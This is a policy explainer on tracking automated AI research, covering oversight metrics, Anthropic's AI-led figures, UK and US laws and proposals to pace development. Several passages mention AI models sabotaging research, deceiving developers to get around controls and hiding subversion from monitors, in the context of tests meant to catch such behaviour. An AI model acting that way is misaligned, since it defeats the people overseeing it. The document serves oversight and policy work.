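The workshop didn't settle on strong policy recommendations, but the report offers options, including a two-tier system in which companies would give detailed information to the government and a more general account to the public. The US government could ask for the information through its existing voluntary partnerships with companies, or require it under laws such as the Defense Production Act. The report also suggests protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Most existing protections cover only reports of illegal conduct, and an alarming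 acceleration in research might not break any law.

Toner and colleagues warn that mandatory reporting could backfire. Some participants with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally with agencies, and a legal duty might give company lawyers more say over what is shared. Requirements written into law could also go out of date. These risks are real, but informal sharing depends on the company's goodwill and gives the public no information. Companies may also choose what to share in order to attract investors.

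### Fourteen metrics and the oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Ten provide evidence about the extent of automation, five about the pace of progress and ten about oversight. Several serve more than one purpose.

| What the metrics inform | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Extent only | How the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending |
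| Extent and pace | Scores on tests of AI research ability; gains in computing efficiency |
| Extent and oversight | AI's role in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; what AI has permission to do |
| All three | Comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; staff surveys; researchers' headcount and performance |
| Oversight only | Tests of whether monitoring catches sabotage; misalignment tests; defects in AI's work; real attempts by AI to subvert research |

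Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The *oversight gap* is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. They distinguish both of these amounts from oversight capacity, which is how much oversight a company could provide with its expertise, staff and tools.

This invented example measures all of these in hours of review per week.

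| | Before a new model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Review needed | 80 | 150 |
| Review the company could do | 100 | 160 |
| Review it does | 70 | 70 |
| Oversight gap | 10 | 80 |

The new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one but produces far more work, so more review is needed. It also helps with reviewing, which gives the company enough capacity to close the gap between the review needed and the review done. But the managers use the time saved to run more experiments, so the gap grows from 10 hours to 80.

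In practice, nobody can observe how many hours of review a process needs, so Chan and colleagues suggest looking at defects instead. A company would randomly sample AI's output, such as code changes or analyses of experiments, and record how people reviewed each item, what was wrong with it and when somebody noticed. If defects become more common while the amount of review stays the same, the need for oversight has probably grown. Defects in code are fairly easy to define, but an error in a scientific analysis may go unnoticed for months.

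To measure capacity, a company could tell an AI to sabotage experiments in a closed copy of its research environment and count how often its monitoring caught the attempts. This wouldn't show whether the AI would sabotage anything without being told to, so Chan and colleagues also want companies to record real incidents. A fall in recorded incidents could mean that fewer occurred or that the AI had become better at hiding them.

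One proposal for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, is a short survey at sign-off. Staff would record whether AI had supplied the options, analysed them or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. The survey would help identify AI influence that a permission list can miss. For example, the list might require a person to approve every training run even though that person always accepts the AI's advice.

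Several of the metrics can also show whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research. For example, a staff survey might find that AI makes the teams improving a model's abilities twice as productive and the safety teams only 1.3 times as productive. A company-wide average would hide this difference.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics would reveal automation only after it had happened. A large change in the pace of progress could also appear as only a small change in a metric. Suppose AI does 95% of research tasks, but the remaining 5% limit how fast research can go. Automating those would raise the published share by only five points, while progress might become several times faster. Headcount could also mislead, since people may become more valuable to a company just before it can do without them.

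### One metric in detail: computing's share of spending

The capital share of research spending is simple to calculate:

computing costs for research / total research spending × 100.

Total spending includes staff, computing and everything else. If AI takes over work that people used to do, money should move from salaries to computing, raising computing's share of the total. Companies already keep this data for budgeting and taxes, so Chan and colleagues consider the metric highly feasible.

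They also warn that it is ambiguous. In this invented example, a laboratory starts with a capital share of 60%. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| What changes | All computing | Computing used by the lab's AI agents | Staff | Other | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 50 | 300 | 100 | 60% |
| Agents replace half the staff | 750 | 200 | 150 | 100 | 75% |
| The lab does a much bigger training run | 1,200 | 50 | 300 | 100 | 75% |
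| The price of computing doubles | 1,200 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Agents do more while training gets cheaper | 600 | 250 | 300 | 100 | 60% |

Three different changes raise the capital share to 75%, and only one involves more automation. In the last row, the lab uses five times as much computing for its agents, but the capital share stays the same.

A second metric, how the company divides its computing power, largely solves the problem. Agents use about 8% of it at the start, 27% after they replace half the staff, and 42% in the last row. Their share falls to 4% with the bigger training run and stays at 8% when prices double.

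Chan and colleagues rate the capital share as moderately sensitive commercially and the division of computing power as highly sensitive, because competitors would learn from the latter how large a company's resources are and how productively the company uses them. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for both metrics, as well as for AI's role in high-stakes decisions and its attempts to subvert research.

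Governments could then publish averages for the whole industry. Averages would protect the companies but could conceal the most important case, a single company far above the rest. If six companies are the same size, and agents use 10% of computing power at five of them and 60% at the sixth, the average is about 18%. A regulator worried about one company pulling ahead would need each company's figure, even if the public saw only the average.

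### Anthropic's measurements

In September 2026, Anthropic published three measurements of its own AI development: how much of the research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* argues that the public needs such information while the world considers slowing AI development.

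The first figure, 26%, got the most attention, and Campbell (2026) put it in the headline of *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues describe it as the share of work that AI completed "with only high-level supervision" in August. The share had been 1% five months earlier.

By this description, "AI-led" measures autonomy. The other 74% could include tasks where AI did nearly everything under close direction, so the figure is compatible with AI writing most of the company's code.

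The cut-off between close and high-level supervision can also make change look more sudden than it is. Suppose AI does 80% of the labour on 40 of 100 equal pieces of work, but people check each step, so none of the 40 counts as AI-led. If staff then check only the final result on 25 of them, a quarter of all the work becomes AI-led, although AI may be doing hardly any more of the labour. Better models probably explain much of Anthropic's increase, since they give staff a reason to check less. But readers can't tell from the figure alone whether the AI improved or staff changed their habits.

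The share also depends on whether it is measured in tasks or in time. If AI leads 26 one-hour tasks and people lead 74 eight-hour tasks, AI leads 26% of the tasks but only about 4% of the hours.

A company's own figure is best for showing a trend, if the company keeps the same definition and samples its work the same way each time. A rise from 1% to 26% is too big to dismiss as noise. The figure is poor evidence for comparing companies. OpenAI estimated that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, but that is a success rate on tasks people chose to give them, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI was further ahead than the company that reported 26%.

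Companies have reasons to overstate their figures, which may impress investors, and to understate them, which may keep regulators away. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor the metrics, verify safety practices and report incidents. They could check whether the company had counted correctly, but might still disagree with it about what counts as high-level supervision.

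Outside evaluators also need the right to say what they had to leave out. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace is a useful precedent. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust, even though they couldn't check the result.

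The other two measurements make the first easier to interpret. A growing AI-led share would be less worrying if oversight of the agents were also improving. Anthropic showed that a company can reveal something about the sensitive subject of computing allocation by publishing a snapshot of its own, though Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of the split between capabilities and safety.

### What the UK government wants to know

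The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and advises on their risks. On 30 November 2026, it published *Technical primer*, an introduction to automated AI research that also covers the evidence that would help governments and the public track it. The primer treats automation as the growing delegation of research work to AI. It reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, with no human intervention, and says progress could slow down as well as speed up.

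The institute is concerned that, before full automation, faster research could bring forward dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and leave too little time to measure them and to develop and test safeguards. It also notes that as AI does more of the work, each generation of AI has more influence on the next.

To address the first concern, governments need evidence about the speed of safety work as well as the speed of research. Suppose evaluators need eight weeks to test a new model properly. They can keep up with a company that finishes a model every 20 weeks, but not with one that finishes a model every six. A government could track this by asking companies how long testing takes and how often they finish a model, without having to decide whether AI is an assistant or a researcher.

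The second concern calls for records of what one model contributed to the next, such as training data, code and tests. If evaluators later found a hidden fault in the older model, the records would show where to look for it in the newer one.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the AI Security Institute said that risks were emerging earlier, during development itself, and that several existing practices had fallen behind. For now, the institute wants to work with companies on voluntary practices and isn't seeking to mandate requirements, but it says that best practice could later inform formal technical standards. Starting with voluntary practices is sensible if companies cooperate, since standards written too early could fix the wrong metrics in place, but it gives the government little power over a company that refuses.

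### What existing laws require

Existing laws on advanced AI cover some risks from AI used inside companies, but none of the three main laws requires developers to report how much of their research is done by AI.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest. Signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025, it was the first US state law aimed at the largest AI developers. Each large developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

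SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. This requirement overlaps with Chan and colleagues' metric on attempts to subvert research, but the law covers only serious cases. A company could go from 1% to 90% AI-led research without having an incident to report. It would have to mention the change in its quarterly summary only if it had treated the change as part of a catastrophic risk.

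New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows a similar approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and creates a state office to oversee the developers. The shorter deadline helps after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't apply to a steady increase in automation, because that isn't an incident.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists automating AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when identifying systemic risks. A company that signs the code therefore has to consider research automation, but it doesn't have to publish a series of figures on how far it has gone.

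Toner and colleagues point out that the AI Act may not reach models that a company uses internally outside the EU. An American company could use a model for its own research for months before offering it in Europe, and the model may do the most to speed up its successor's development during those months. Toner and colleagues conclude that the EU code and SB 53 do little to make the indicators of research automation visible.

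### Proposals to limit the pace

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In response, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes 23 recommendations it describes as "low-regret", meaning worth adopting even if research doesn't accelerate as feared.

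They summarise the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research. The letter was more cautious. It said the companies believed they could be close to automating it, and did not say "fully". A system that does most of the work under supervision would fit the letter's wording but not the summary's. A law that used the letter's wording would leave it unclear whether full automation was required.

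In the intelligence explosion paper, Chan and colleagues, who include scientists at both OpenAI and Anthropic, ask for embedded auditors and required reporting. The reports would cover the extent of automation, the pace of progress, the division of spending and AI's role in high-stakes decisions. The paper also proposes limiting how fast AI's capabilities grow, and monitoring high-stakes experiments with the option to shut them down. Reporting complements these limits because enforcing a limit on growth requires measuring the pace of progress.

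In November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss is a measure of its average error. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity:

perplexity = e^loss.

A loss of 1.61 gives a perplexity of 5, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely continuations. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on a common set of fixed limits on a continuous measure and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

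Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how much research they can do. A company at the limit could stay within it while using reinforcement learning to keep improving its model's research ability.

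### Amodei's principles and the objections

Amodei's essay of 30 November set out five principles for AI legislation, and his proposals include speed limits. He argues that the size of the risk depends on choices by developers and governments, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He also disclosed a delay in training at Anthropic, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

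The proposals face political obstacles. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that US legislation has largely stalled and that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats, who have been more supportive, take control of both houses of Congress in January, but the White House could still resist a bill. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

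*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and stresses that he wants the government to impose his rules on every frontier company. A competitor could reasonably suspect his motives, because limiting everyone's speed tends to keep the leader ahead. This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the limit, but it isn't evidence that a limit would be harmful.

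Measurement is harder. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it scaled the scores. If a law prohibited progress at more than twice the historical pace, the same models and data could put Anthropic well within the limit or far beyond it. The law would have to specify the index, the baseline period and who does the calculation. Companies would then have a strong reason to improve in ways that the index missed.

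A national limit also wouldn't bind companies in other countries. The July letter asked for international coordination for this reason, but each government would then need to verify figures from companies it doesn't supervise.

### Fixed triggers or regular reports

The advantage of a fixed trigger is that everyone knows in advance what should happen and when. Regular reports can show that AI leads 26% of a company's research without obliging anyone to act. But a trigger depends on clear measurements, and in August Anthropic's own figures were too close to its threshold to determine whether the company had crossed it.

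Triggers also reward companies for staying just below the threshold. Suppose a law imposed new duties once AI led 25% of a company's research. A company at 26% could have people briefly approve each step of a few tasks, reclassify those tasks as closely supervised and report 24%. Without a threshold, the company would gain much less from doing this. Reporting several metrics together would make the reclassification easier to spot, because the time researchers spent on review would barely have risen.

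Commercial secrecy affects both approaches. A regulator can't enforce a trigger on research automation unless it sees much of the data that companies want to protect. Confidential reports reduce the risk of helping competitors, but they leave the public dependent on the regulator's judgement. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a few coarse figures for each company and let government evaluators inspect the rest.

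Late detection may be the most serious problem for regular reports. Between March and August 2026, Anthropic's AI-led share nearly doubled each month on average. At that rate it grows about sevenfold in three months, so one quarterly report could show 3% and the next 21%. Growth must slow as the share approaches 100%, but by then most of the change has already happened, and annual reports could miss it altogether.

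A law could deal with this by requiring regular reports, plus a notice to the regulator whenever a figure moves by a set amount between reports. If the amount were ten percentage points, a rise from 1% to 26% would produce two extra notices, at 11% and 21%. Each notice could start an inquiry without automatically stopping the research. A false alarm would then take up only some of the evaluators' time, so the regulator could set the trigger low. A halt would be far more disruptive, and would need evidence from several metrics and from people who had seen the work.
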